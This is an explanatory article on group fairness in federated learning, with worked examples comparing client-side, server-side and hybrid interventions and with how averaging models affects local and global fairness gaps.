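# Fairness in federated learning: why client-side and server-side interventions are combined

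## Federated learning, group fairness and the two places to intervene

Federated learning trains a single machine learning model on data that stay with their owners. The participants, called clients, may be hospitals, banks or phones. Each trains a copy of the model on its own records and uploads only the resulting model update, and a server combines these updates into a global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the typed messages and photographs most useful for training are also very private. Banks and hospitals have a further reason to be interested, because privacy law can stop them from pooling their records.

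Group fairness is about whether a model treats people worse because of a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared. A federated model can be as biased as any other. To reduce the bias, the clients can change how they train, or the server can change how it combines what they send. Most published methods involve both, usually on the grounds that neither is enough alone.

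### One round of training

The standard way to combine updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which comes from the same Google paper. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current global model.
2. Each of these clients runs gradient descent on its own data, which means adjusting the model's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, a measure of prediction error. It makes one or more passes over its data.
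3. Each client uploads its adjusted model.
4. The server averages the uploaded models, parameter by parameter, and the next round starts from the average.

The average gives each client a weight proportional to its number of data points:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of data points that client has, and $n$ is the total across all clients. Suppose one client has 900 data points and the other has 100. If the large client returns 2.0 for a parameter and the small one returns 4.0, the new global value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 2.2.

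Every round begins with the server sending out one shared model, because averaging the parameters of neural networks may not work if they start from different points. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting points, they got a bad model. When both networks started from the same point, the average was clearly better than either of them.

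With these weights, FedAvg is designed to minimise the average loss over all data points, whoever holds them. This objective doesn't take groups into account, so a model can score well on it while making most of its mistakes on a small group. In *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning*, Abay, Zhou and colleagues (2020) list other sources of bias. Weighting by dataset size favours the populations that produce the most data. Participation can also differ between groups. If phones train only while charging, night-shift workers may join at different times from day-shift workers.

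The uploads themselves can reveal private information. For some simple text models, the update shows exactly which words a user has typed. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' values. FedAvg still works because it needs only a weighted sum. But secure aggregation may make it much harder for a server to reduce bias, because the server can no longer inspect one client's update to judge whether that client is making the model less fair.

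### Three fairness gaps

For example, a lender might use a model to predict who will repay a loan. Here $Y=1$ means an applicant would repay, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model predicts they will, and $A$ is the sensitive attribute, with $A=0$ for the disadvantaged group. Each group has 100 applicants.

| | Group A=0 | Group A=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40 | 60 |
| Would repay, and the model predicts repayment | 24 | 48 |
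| Would default | 60 | 40 |
| Would default, but the model predicts repayment | 6 | 8 |
| All positive predictions | 30 | 56 |

The demographic parity gap, which some papers call statistical parity difference, compares the rates of positive predictions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) = 0.30 - 0.56 = -0.26$$

The equal opportunity gap compares true positive rates, so it looks only at people who would repay:

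$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1) = \tfrac{24}{40} - \tfrac{48}{60} = -0.20$$

The equalized odds gap also takes in false positive rates, which here are 6/60 and 8/40, a difference of −0.10. Researchers turn the two differences into one number in more than one way. A common choice is the larger of the two in absolute size:

$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \right| = 0.20$$

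Abay and colleagues take the mean instead, which gives an absolute difference of 0.15 for the same model. Equalized odds figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

These measures can give different results for the same model. A perfectly accurate model would approve 40 people in one group and 60 in the other. Its equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be −0.20. Whether that gap is unfair depends largely on why the repayment rates differ and how much one trusts the labels.

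The measures are also noisy. Over three repeated runs, Abay and colleagues found a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 for those that take a difference between groups. They call this fairly stable, and it is compared with the ratio of positive rates, which had a standard deviation of 0.55 in one of their settings. But 0.2 is as big as the equal opportunity gap in the table, so an improvement of a few hundredths means little unless it comes from many runs.

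### Global fairness, local fairness and equal accuracy

Any of these gaps depends on whose data go into it. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, separate two levels. Global fairness is a small gap when the model faces all clients' data pooled together. Local fairness is a small gap on one client's data. For equal opportunity, the local gap at client $k$ is

$$F_k = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1, C=k) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1, C=k)$$

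where $C=k$ restricts the calculation to that client, and the global gap is the same expression without $C=k$. If every client's data come from the same distribution, the two levels agree. If not, they can differ a lot, and a model with no gap at any client may still have one overall.

The local gap is undefined for a client with no repaying applicants in one of the groups, because that group has no true positive rate to compare. The server can still compute the global gap, even under secure aggregation, because it only needs two totals across clients for each group: how many people would repay, and how many of those the model predicts will repay.

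Both levels of group fairness differ from equal accuracy across clients, which is the subject of many papers on "fair" federated learning. In *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) found 231 works with "federated" and a fairness word in the title, of which only 48 dealt specifically with group fairness. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, also treat group fairness and uniform performance across clients as separate notions. If every branch of the lender had exactly the applicants in the table, the model would be right 79% of the time at every branch, yet every branch would have an equal opportunity gap of −0.20. Conversely, a model could have no gap between groups at any branch but be 90% accurate at one branch and 60% at another.

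Which level of fairness matters depends on who is assessing the model. A hospital that deploys the model on its own patients needs local fairness, because errors at another hospital that offset its own don't help its patients. A regulator looking at the whole population needs global fairness. The same model may have to satisfy both, and Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, criticise the field for paying too little attention to cases where several definitions of fairness are relevant at once.

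### How experiments make clients differ

Most experiments split one public dataset into artificial clients, which lets the researcher set how much the clients differ (their heterogeneity). Researchers usually draw the split from a Dirichlet distribution, where each draw is a set of shares that add up to one. A single parameter, alpha, controls how even the shares are.

*Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) gives each client its own mix of image classes, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter alpha. The mixes become identical as alpha grows without limit, and each client ends up with a single class as alpha approaches zero. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning technique, still describes Dirichlet splits as common practice and uses an alpha of 0.5 for severe heterogeneity.

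Ezzeldin and colleagues adapted the idea to fairness by dividing up demographic groups. For each group they draw one share per client and hand out that group's data accordingly. Their example with five clients uses Adult, a dataset from the US census in which the task is to predict who earns over $50,000 a year:

| Client | Alpha 0.1: A=0 | Alpha 0.1: A=1 | Alpha 10: A=0 | Alpha 10: A=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
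| 0 | 269 | 615 | 1,505 | 3,585 |
| 1 | 128 | 29,839 | 876 | 5,695 |
| 2 | 418 | 74 | 978 | 7,261 |
| 3 | 43 | 392 | 601 | 5,848 |
| 4 | 4,196 | 203 | 1,094 | 8,734 |

At alpha 0.1, client 1 has 83% of all the data but almost nobody from group A=0. Client 4 has 83% of group A=0, the smaller group, but its FedAvg weight is only 12%. At alpha 10 the clients are much more alike, but group A=0 still makes up 30% of client 0's data and between 9% and 13% of each other client's. The same paper uses an alpha as high as 5,000 to make the clients practically identical.

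The share of each group can also vary widely between real clients. When Ezzeldin and colleagues treated US states as clients, the white share of the data ranged from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont.

When data is split by group alone, every client gets a more or less random sample within each group, so the share of positive labels in that group is about the same everywhere, apart from chance. Real branches or hospitals may well differ in that share. Salazar and colleagues describe a harder version, from earlier work by their first author, that draws separate shares for every combination of group and label. Results at "alpha 0.1" are therefore comparable only if the experiments split the data by the same variables. The choice of data is also narrow, with 33 of the 48 works in the survey using Adult, which dates from 1994.

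### Client-side, server-side and hybrid methods

Salazar and colleagues sort the 48 works, published up to March 2025, by where the fairness step happens. Nine propose no method. Of the other 39, 32 are hybrid, four are server-side, two are client-side, and one offers both client-side and hybrid methods.

A client-side intervention changes a client's data, loss, constraints or outputs. Its big advantage is privacy, since nothing about the groups has to leave the client. Each client can also fit the remedy to its own circumstances. But a client has access only to its own data, and if those don't resemble the population, achieving fairness on them may do little to reduce the global gap. Clients' aims may also conflict, and a client with data from only one group has nothing to balance.

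A server-side intervention changes how the server weights, combines or corrects the updates. It is easy to adopt because clients don't have to change anything, and the server can work towards fairness across the whole population. To do that, it usually needs a validation set, a sample of data for measuring fairness gaps, but none of the four server-side works in the survey offers an efficient way to build one. The server may also miss problems particular to one client, and it is a single point of failure.

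Hybrid methods are meant to combine the advantages of client-side and server-side methods. They require more from clients, which often have to send statistics about groups or performance along with their updates, so they tend to need secure aggregation or added random noise to protect privacy. *When the Server Steps In* (2026) criticizes many client-side and server-side methods for needing access to clients' training procedures, suiting only one fairness measure and working only with FedAvg.

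The count mostly reflects what researchers have chosen to build, rather than whether both sides are needed, and "hybrid" covers some quite different designs. FairFed is classed as hybrid, although its paper describes it as server-side. Its server reweights clients that are already reducing bias in their own training, and either part could run without the other. In global reweighting, which Abay and colleagues also proposed, clients send in noisy counts of each group and label, the server uses these to calculate one set of weights for data points, and the clients train with those weights. The two sides carry out a single intervention, so an experimenter can't switch off half of it to measure what the other half contributes.

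### Local reweighting

The client-side method that turns up most often as a baseline is local reweighting, which Abay and colleagues adapted from a technique for pooled data. Each client gives its data points weights that make group and label statistically independent in its own data. A point from group $a$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$W(a,y) = \frac{n_a \, n_y}{n \, n_{a,y}}$$

where all the counts are the client's own: $n_a$ points in the group, $n_y$ with the label, $n_{a,y}$ with both, and $n$ altogether. This is the number of such points to expect if group and label were unrelated, divided by the number actually there.

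Suppose the 200 applicants in the lender's table are one client's training data. There are 100 people in each group and 100 with each label, so each combination would have 50 people if group and label were independent. In group A=0, the 40 people who would repay get a weight of 50/40 = 1.25, and the 60 who would default get 50/60, or about 0.83. In group A=1, the 60 who would repay get about 0.83, and the 40 who would default get 1.25. After weighting, each combination counts as 50 people, and both groups have a repayment rate of one half.

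The client does this once, before training. In the pseudo-code in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023), the client then runs ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss, and the server averages as usual. The procedure adds no messages and no settings to tune. But it balances the training labels without checking the model's predictions, so a gap can remain if other features, such as postcode or occupation, differ between the groups.

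Suppose the same 200 people are split between two branches, with all of group A=0 at one and all of group A=1 at the other. At each branch $n_a = n$ and $n_{a,y} = n_y$, so every weight is 1 and the method has no effect. Weights computed from the pooled counts would still be 1.25 and 0.83, but someone has to add up the counts, and the server is the obvious choice.

The sources disagree about how much this matters in less extreme cases. In tests with two equal-sized clients, Abay and colleagues found local reweighting effective on most measures even when one group made up just 1% of a client's data. Salazar and colleagues, relying on the FairFed paper, call local reweighting less practical in the real world because clients differ so much. To settle this, researchers could train the same model with no fairness step, with only the client's step, with only the server's step, and with both, then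 measure the gaps globally and locally. The results would show whether each step fails alone and whether the combination does better.

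## Two university departments: fair at each client, unfair overall

The client's step can fail, as simple arithmetic shows. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* gives the example of a college with two departments, each a client. The sensitive attribute is gender, and a positive prediction is an offer of a place.

| Department | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
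|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| B | 10 | 8 (80%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| Both | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

Each department admits women and men at the same rate, so both local demographic parity gaps are zero. The global gap is 0.26 − 0.74 = −0.48, because most women apply to the department that rejects most of its applicants. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds in every part of a population disappears or reverses in the whole.

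Local reweighting doesn't help here either. If these decisions are the training labels, group and label are already independent within each department, so every weight is 1.

Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the departments' admission rates. As long as each department treats women and men alike, the global gap is

$$(0.9\,r_A + 0.1\,r_B) - (0.1\,r_A + 0.9\,r_B) = 0.8\,(r_A - r_B)$$

The gap closes only if both departments admit the same share of their applicants, and neither can match the other's rate without knowing it. Whether the college should close the gap may depend on why women apply to department A and why that department has so few places.

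### Fair overall, unfair at both clients

A model can also be unfair at each client but fair overall. *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking* (Rychener, Kuhn and Hu, 2025) describes a model that scores people at two clients, each with half of each group. At client 1, scores are normally distributed with mean 1 for group A=0 and mean 0 for group A=1. At client 2, the means are swapped. The standard deviation is always 1. Across both clients, half of each group's scores come from the distribution with mean 1 and half from the one with mean 0, so the two groups have identical distributions overall.

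Suppose the model approves anyone who scores above 0.5. At client 1, it then approves 69% of group A=0 and 31% of group A=1, and at client 2 these rates are reversed. The local gaps are +0.38 and −0.38, but overall the model approves half of each group.

A client can add a penalty to its loss that is zero only if the model's scores have the same distribution in both groups. Rychener and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that the clients' penalties, weighted by client size, do not in general add up to the same penalty computed on the pooled data. Here the pooled penalty is zero, but both local penalties are positive. Clients that minimise their own penalties are therefore working towards a different goal from global fairness.

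They also tested this in a simulation with ten clients of 200 data points each, where the favoured group alternated from one client to the next. The best classifier was perfectly accurate and approved half of each group overall, yet at every client it approved over 99% of one group and under 1% of the other. Local penalties pushed the model away from this classifier and accuracy fell, while narrowing the local gaps didn't necessarily narrow the global one.

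That simulation is close to a worst case. Rychener and colleagues also tested real criminal records, split among three clients by age. Local penalties did about as well as training on pooled data when the fairness requirement was loose, and lost a lot of accuracy only when the global gap had to fall below 0.1.

### A bound on the global gap

*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* proves that every local gap can be zero while the global gap is close to 1, and vice versa. The first case occurs when department A has 99% of the women and 1% of the men and rejects everyone, while department B admits everyone. Then 1% of women and 99% of men get in. The reverse occurs when the departments are the same size, each has equal numbers of women and men, and department A admits only the men while department B admits only the women.

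Any weighted sum of the college's two local gaps is zero, but its global gap is not, so no fixed set of weights can turn local gaps into the global gap. Keeping the signs of the local gaps is enough in Rychener and colleagues' example, where +0.38 and −0.38 average to zero, but it makes no difference to the college. A server needs the counts behind the local gaps to work out the global one.

The two levels are closer when the clients are alike. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the same paper proves that the global gap $G$ satisfies

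$$|G| \le L + H$$

where $L$ is the largest local gap in absolute size and $H$ is a heterogeneity coefficient. Write $p_k$ for the share of all women who apply to department $k$, and $q_k$ for the share of all men. The paper's definition then comes down to

$$H = \max_k \left| \frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1 \right|$$

For equal opportunity, the shares count only people with positive labels. Either way, $H$ doesn't depend on the model, so the server can compute it before training. The theorem doesn't cover calibration, which requires positive predictions to be equally reliable for both groups, because its denominators depend on the model's predictions.

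The proof is short. Let $r_k$ be the admission rate for men at department $k$.

1. The rate for women at department $k$ is at most $r_k + L$. The overall rate for women averages the departments' rates with weights $p_k$, so it is at most $L + \sum_k p_k r_k$.
2. The overall rate for men is $\sum_k q_k r_k$. Subtracting it leaves a gap of at most $L + \sum_k (p_k - q_k)\, r_k$, which is the same as $L + \sum_k q_k r_k \left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right)$.
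3. No bracket exceeds $H$, no rate exceeds 1, and the $q_k$ add up to 1. The last sum is therefore at most $H$.
4. Starting instead from a rate for women of at least $r_k - L$ gives the same limit in the other direction.

For the college, $p_k/q_k$ is 0.9/0.1 = 9 at department A and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 at department B. The coefficient is the larger of 8 and 0.89, so the bound is 8. No gap can exceed 1, so the theorem does not restrict the gap here.

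Now suppose 52 women and 48 men apply to department A, and 48 women and 52 men apply to department B. The coefficient is 52/48 − 1 = 0.083. If neither local gap is above 0.02, the global gap can't be above 0.103, which is a useful guarantee. The true gap may be much smaller. For example, it would be −0.024 with no local gaps and the old admission rates of 20% and 80%.

Most of the slack comes from step 3. If we stop at step 2 and use only the fact that rates lie between 0 and 1, we get a sharper limit of $L$ plus the sum of the positive differences $p_k - q_k$. The table compares the two limits for $L = 0$. It includes the five-client splits of the Adult census data from Ezzeldin and colleagues, and it gives $H$ for both orderings of the groups, since either group can come first in the definition.

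| Split | $H$ | $H$ with the groups swapped | Sharper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | 8 | 8 | 0.80 |
| College, 52 to 48 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.04 |
| Adult, Dirichlet alpha 10 | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Adult, Dirichlet alpha 0.1 | 126 | 37 | 0.94 |

Even at alpha 10, where the clients look fairly similar, the published bound is too loose to be very useful. The theorem therefore gives little reason to rely on local fairness unless clients are nearly identical. It also assumes that the same model is tested at every client. In practice, each client debiases its own copy and the server averages the copies, which can change the gaps again.

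According to another theorem in the paper, the global gap stays at zero whatever the clients' relative sizes if each client has the same rate for both groups and all clients share that rate. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary, although the 2023 version states that it is necessary. If each department had equal numbers of female and male applicants, rates of 20% for both groups in one department and 80% for both in the other would leave no global gap, whatever the departments' sizes.

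### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

If clients do differ, it helps to know how much of the global gap a local remedy could remove. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, work this out with information theory. They measure global disparity as the mutual information between group and prediction, which is the number of bits that a decision reveals about a person's group:

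$$I(A;\hat{Y}) = \sum_{a,\hat{y}} P(a,\hat{y}) \log_2 \frac{P(a,\hat{y})}{P(a)\,P(\hat{y})}$$

Global disparity is zero exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity. Local disparity, $I(A;\hat{Y} \mid C)$, is how much someone who already knows the client learns about $A$ from the decision, averaged over clients in proportion to their data. It is zero exactly when the model satisfies parity at every client. The college has a global disparity of 0.17 bits and a local disparity of zero.

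Hamman's (2023) plain-language summary, also called *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, uses the example of three banks. Bank A has mostly older customers, Bank B has a mixture and Bank C has mostly younger ones. The summary has no figures, but suppose each bank has 100 applicants, of whom 90, 50 and 10 are older. The model approves 80% of applicants at Bank A, 50% at Bank B and 20% at Bank C, whatever their age. No bank has an approval gap between age groups, but across all three the model approves 66% of older applicants and 34% of younger ones.

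All the disparity in this example is redundant, meaning that the decision and the bank carry the same information about age. An approved applicant probably comes from Bank A, and Bank A's customers are mostly older. Redundant disparity adds only to the global disparity, because an approval reveals nothing more about age once the bank is known.

Unique disparity is the information about a person's group that you can get from the decision but not from knowing their client. If all three banks had the same age mix and the model approved only older people, all the disparity would be unique and would appear both locally and globally.

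Masked disparity is information about a sensitive attribute, such as age, that appears only when the decision and the client are both known. Suppose two banks have even age mixes, and the model approves only older people at one and only younger people at the other. Whether an approved person is older or younger can't be inferred from the approval alone, but it can be if the bank is also known. Masked disparity therefore adds only to the local total.

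The totals are

$$I(A;\hat{Y}) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}, \qquad I(A;\hat{Y} \mid C) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}$$

Formally, the unique part is the smallest local disparity across all joint distributions that preserve both the relation between group and decision and the relation between group and client. Subtracting it from each total gives the other two parts. None of the three can be negative, so they can't cancel each other.

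Removing all local disparity removes the unique and masked parts but may leave the redundant part. Removing all global disparity may leave the masked part. The redundant part can't exceed $I(A;C)$, the information that the client alone gives about the group, so local fairness guarantees global fairness if every client has the same mix of groups.

With uneven mixes, the model can still satisfy both if every client has the same approval rate and no local gap. For example, each bank could approve 50% of each group. If only Bank B changed its decisions, it would have to approve 98% of its younger applicants and 2% of its older ones to close the global gap, which would remove redundant disparity by creating masked disparity.

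Hamman and Dutta tested a local remedy on the Adult dataset, with two clients and gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained a small neural network with FedAvg, then trained it again with a demographic parity penalty added to each client's loss.

| How they split the data | Penalty | Local disparity (bits) | Global disparity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 0.0359 | 0.0359 |
| At random | Yes | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
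| Mostly women at one client, mostly men at the other | No | 0.0014 | 0.0431 |
| Mostly women at one client, mostly men at the other | Yes | 0.0110 | 0.0626 |
| Mostly high-earning men and low-earning women at one client, the rest at the other | No | 0.1761 | 0.0317 |
| Mostly high-earning men and low-earning women at one client, the rest at the other | Yes | 0.0935 | 0.0418 |

The penalty cut both local and global disparity by 83% when the clients were alike. When the gender mix differed between clients, there was almost no local disparity to remove, and both disparities rose. In the last split, the penalty nearly halved local disparity, but global disparity rose by about a third. These are single figures without a spread over repeated runs. Hamman and Dutta call the penalty naive, so a better local method might avoid these increases, but it still couldn't remove redundant disparity just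 by making each client fair.

Another test varied the share of women at one client. When it was 33%, the same as in the whole dataset, global disparity was 0.034 bits, all of it unique, the part that counts at both levels. At 50%, global disparity was similar, at 0.041 bits, but only 0.002 bits of that was unique.

### The accuracy cost of meeting both limits

Closing a gap usually means making some decisions that contradict the labels. Suppose everyone in the college's table who got a place was qualified, and nobody else was. The existing decisions are then 100% accurate and leave no local gaps.

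To close only the global gap, the college could admit 24 unqualified women to department A and turn down 24 qualified men at department B. Half of the women and half of the men would get in, and accuracy would be 76%, with 48 of the 200 decisions wrong. No other way of closing the gap would be more accurate. But each department would favour women by 27 percentage points.

To close the local gaps as well, both departments must admit the same share of applicants. Moving their admission rates from 20% and 80% to any common rate in between takes at least 60 wrong decisions, so accuracy can't exceed 70%.

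Hamman and Dutta turn this kind of calculation into a general optimisation problem. With the mix of groups, clients and labels held fixed, they find the decisions that make the fewest errors while keeping global and local disparity below chosen limits. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the true optimum, and the clients only have to supply counts. In a simulation where each of two clients had 90% of its people from one group, no model with zero disparity at both levels could be more than 64% accurate. A trained model will usually be less accurate than the calculated maximum, because the basic version of the problem allows any decisions, including perfect ones.

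In *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy trained models lose when they must meet fairness limits. They start from a FedAvg model, and the clients send the server counts of its predictions by group and label. The server then solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, to find the rates that give the highest accuracy while meeting a local fairness limit, a global one or both. Each client overrides some predictions at random to reach its own rates.

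The table shows their averages over five runs on two datasets. They split Adult into two clients by whether people had a doctorate, and measured the demographic parity gap between women and men. The other dataset has 10,000 images of skin lesions with four possible diagnoses, and they split it into five clients by patients' age. For this dataset, the gap is the largest difference between women and men in the rate of correct diagnosis. The local gap is an average over clients.

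| Limits | Adult: local gap | Adult: global gap | Adult: accuracy | Skin: local gap | Skin: global gap | Skin: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.287 | 0.226 | 84.5% | 0.421 | 0.198 | 75.4% |
| Local only | 0.044 | 0.023 | 81.0% | 0.116 | 0.161 | 69.5% |
| Global only | 0.155 | 0.003 | 81.0% | 0.241 | 0.048 | 74.9% |
| Both | 0.039 | 0.003 | 81.0% | 0.113 | 0.056 | 69.4% |

On Adult, meeting both limits reduced accuracy no more than meeting one. On the skin images, the local limit reduced accuracy substantially, but adding the global limit reduced it by only another 0.1 points and cut the global gap by about two thirds. Real conflicts can therefore be much milder than the one in the college example, but they still occur. On a third dataset, about health insurance with US states as clients, the global limit alone raised the average local gap from 0.103 to 0.163.

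The loss of accuracy also grew with heterogeneity. Duan and colleagues redistributed the skin images in two ways, first so that women made up 40% of every client's data, and then so that their share ranged from 10% to 90% across clients. Cutting both gaps from 0.3 to 0.05 reduced accuracy by 5.5% of its initial value in the even case and 8.1% in the uneven one. When the local gap was already limited to 0.05, tightening the global limit from 0.3 to 0.05 did not reduce accuracy in the even case, but reduced it by 2.5% in the uneven one. The linear program covers only some of the achievable rates, so the true minimum losses may be smaller.

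### Conflicts that coordination can't remove

The college's conflict depends on the fairness measure. Demographic parity conflicts with accuracy here because the departments have different shares of qualified applicants, and improving the model can't change those shares. As with the lender, perfect decisions leave no equal opportunity gap, either within a department or overall, so a conflict arises under that measure only when the model makes mistakes. Better features or more data might reduce those mistakes.

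In either case, a server can help by combining the counts and telling each department what rate to aim for, which neither could work out alone. That would let the college reach 70% accuracy with no demographic parity gap within the departments or overall. But 70% is the limit for decisions with no gap at either level, however the departments and the server divide the work of making them fair. To exceed it, the college has to accept a gap in at least one department or overall.

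## Two clients with linear models: what averaging does to fairness

In the admissions example, each department made its own decisions. Federated clients also have to share a model, and averaging their models can reopen a fairness gap that a client has closed on its own data.

A made-up example, invented for illustration, shows how this happens. Two bank branches score loan applicants with a linear model, which multiplies each of an applicant's features by a parameter and adds up the results. If $x$ stands for the features and $\theta$ for the parameters, the score is $\theta \cdot x$. Let $\delta_k$ be the average features of group A=1 at branch $k$ minus those of group A=0. The gap in mean score between the groups at that branch is then

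$$\theta \cdot \delta_k$$

### Two fair models with an unfair average

Suppose the two features are income and years at the current address, measured on a common scale. At branch 1, the groups differ by one unit in average income but have the same average years at their address, so $\delta_1 = (1,0)$. At branch 2, the groups have the same average income but differ by one unit in average years at their address, so $\delta_2 = (0,1)$.

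Branch 1 can close its gap by ignoring income, and branch 2 can close its own by ignoring years at the address. Each model is fair at home and unfair at the other branch:

| Model | Gap at branch 1 | Gap at branch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch 1's upload, (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Branch 2's upload, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Equal average, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Other weights don't help. If the server weights branch 1's upload by $w$ and branch 2's by $1-w$, the average is $(1-w, w)$ and the gaps are $1-w$ and $w$. The gaps add up to 1, so at least one branch has a gap of 0.5 or more. If each branch has half of each group, the global gap is 0.5 for any $w$.

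With only these two features, only the model (0, 0) has no gap at either branch, and it gives everyone the same score. If the branches also record past repayments, and the groups have the same average on this third feature at both branches, then the model (0, 0, 1) is fair at both and still useful. The server can't get it by averaging (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), because every average of these has a zero in third place. If both branches also use the third feature and upload (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), the gaps are still $1-w$ and $w$. To reach a fair model, branch 1 would have to stop using years at the address. That feature causes no gap there and may well help to predict repayment, so branch 1 has no reason to drop it unless it knows about branch 2.

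Repeated rounds can reduce the gaps. Suppose both branches start from the average (0.5, 0.5, 1), and each sets the parameter that causes its own gap to zero and changes nothing else. The new average is (0.25, 0.25, 1), so the gaps halve every round and soon become negligible. But if each branch also trains for accuracy until the parameter that causes the other branch's gap is back at 1, the branches upload the same models every round and the gaps stay at 0.5. The outcome depends on how strongly the clients penalise gaps and how far they train between averages.

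The problem also occurs in trained models. *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a case where every client makes its own model fair by adding a fairness penalty to its loss, yet the global model stays unfair.

### What the server's weights can do

Now suppose three clients train without any fairness step, and their uploads have global gaps in mean score of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Because the model is linear, the gap of a weighted average is the weighted average of the gaps:

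$$0.20\,w_1 + 0.15\,w_2 + 0.10\,w_3 \ge 0.10$$

The lowest value the server can reach by choosing weights is 0.10, and only by giving the third client all the weight, which discards what the other two have learned.

Suppose the first client then debiases its training, and its new upload has a global gap of −0.05, in favour of the other group. The server can bring the gap to zero by giving this upload a weight of 2/3 and the 0.10 upload a weight of 1/3. It can also reach zero while keeping all three clients, with weights of 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7.

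| | Equal weights | Weights chosen for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No client debiases | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| The first client debiases | 0.07 | 0 |

Client-side interventions change the updates that clients send, and the server's weights determine how much each update counts in the average. FairFed, by Ezzeldin and colleagues, bases these weights on how each client's local fairness gap compares with the global one.

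In this example, neither the clients nor the server can close the gap alone, but with other numbers either could. If the first client had debiased its model further, to a gap of −0.25, equal weights would have given zero. If one of the original uploads had favoured the other group, the server could have reached zero without any debiasing by clients. To reach zero, the server needs either an upload with no gap or uploads with gaps in both directions.

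Local gaps are harder to close by adjusting the weights. With $K$ clients there are $K$ local gaps, but the server can choose only $K-1$ weights freely because the weights must sum to 1. In the two-branch example, the server had two gaps to close and only one free weight.

The server can also add its own update to the average, as it does in *When the Server Steps In*. It can then reach models that no weighting of the uploads would give.

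### Decisions and deep networks

Equal mean scores don't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose there are two features, each 0 or 1. In group A=0, half the people have 1 for both features and half have 0 for both. In group A=1, half have 1 for the first feature only and half for the second only. A lender approves anyone who scores above 0.6.

The models (1, 0) and (0, 1) each approve half of each group. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), gives people in group A=0 a score of 1 or 0, so it still approves half of them. It gives everyone in group A=1 a score of 0.5 and approves none of them. The mean score is 0.5 in both groups for all three models, but the approval gap rises from 0 for each original model to 0.5 for their average. A server therefore can't work out the averaged model's approval gap from the gaps of the uploaded models, and someone has to test the averaged model on data.

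Deep networks are even less predictable than linear models because their outputs aren't linear in their parameters. Even the gap in mean score may fall outside the range of gaps in the uploaded models. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), which covers the merging of fine-tuned models, describes how averaging two networks that organise data differently can give a model unlike either. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that clients with biases in different directions can produce a global model more biased than any of them. With linear models, opposite biases would at least partly cancel.

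### Bias propagation between US states

Only experiments can show how much bias averaging adds in practice. The best-known ones are in Chang and Shokri's *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023), which used US census data and treated the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients. Each client had 1,000 training points and 2,000 test points. The clients trained small neural networks to predict whether people earn over $50,000, have a job or have public health insurance. Chang and Shokri also divided celebrity photographs among clients at random, and the networks predicted whether each person was young.

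For each task, the table compares models that the clients trained alone, a model trained on the pooled data, and a model trained with FedAvg. It shows the local equalized odds gap, averaged over clients and five runs.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Trained alone | Pooled data | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Health insurance, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
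| Health insurance, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Photographs, sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

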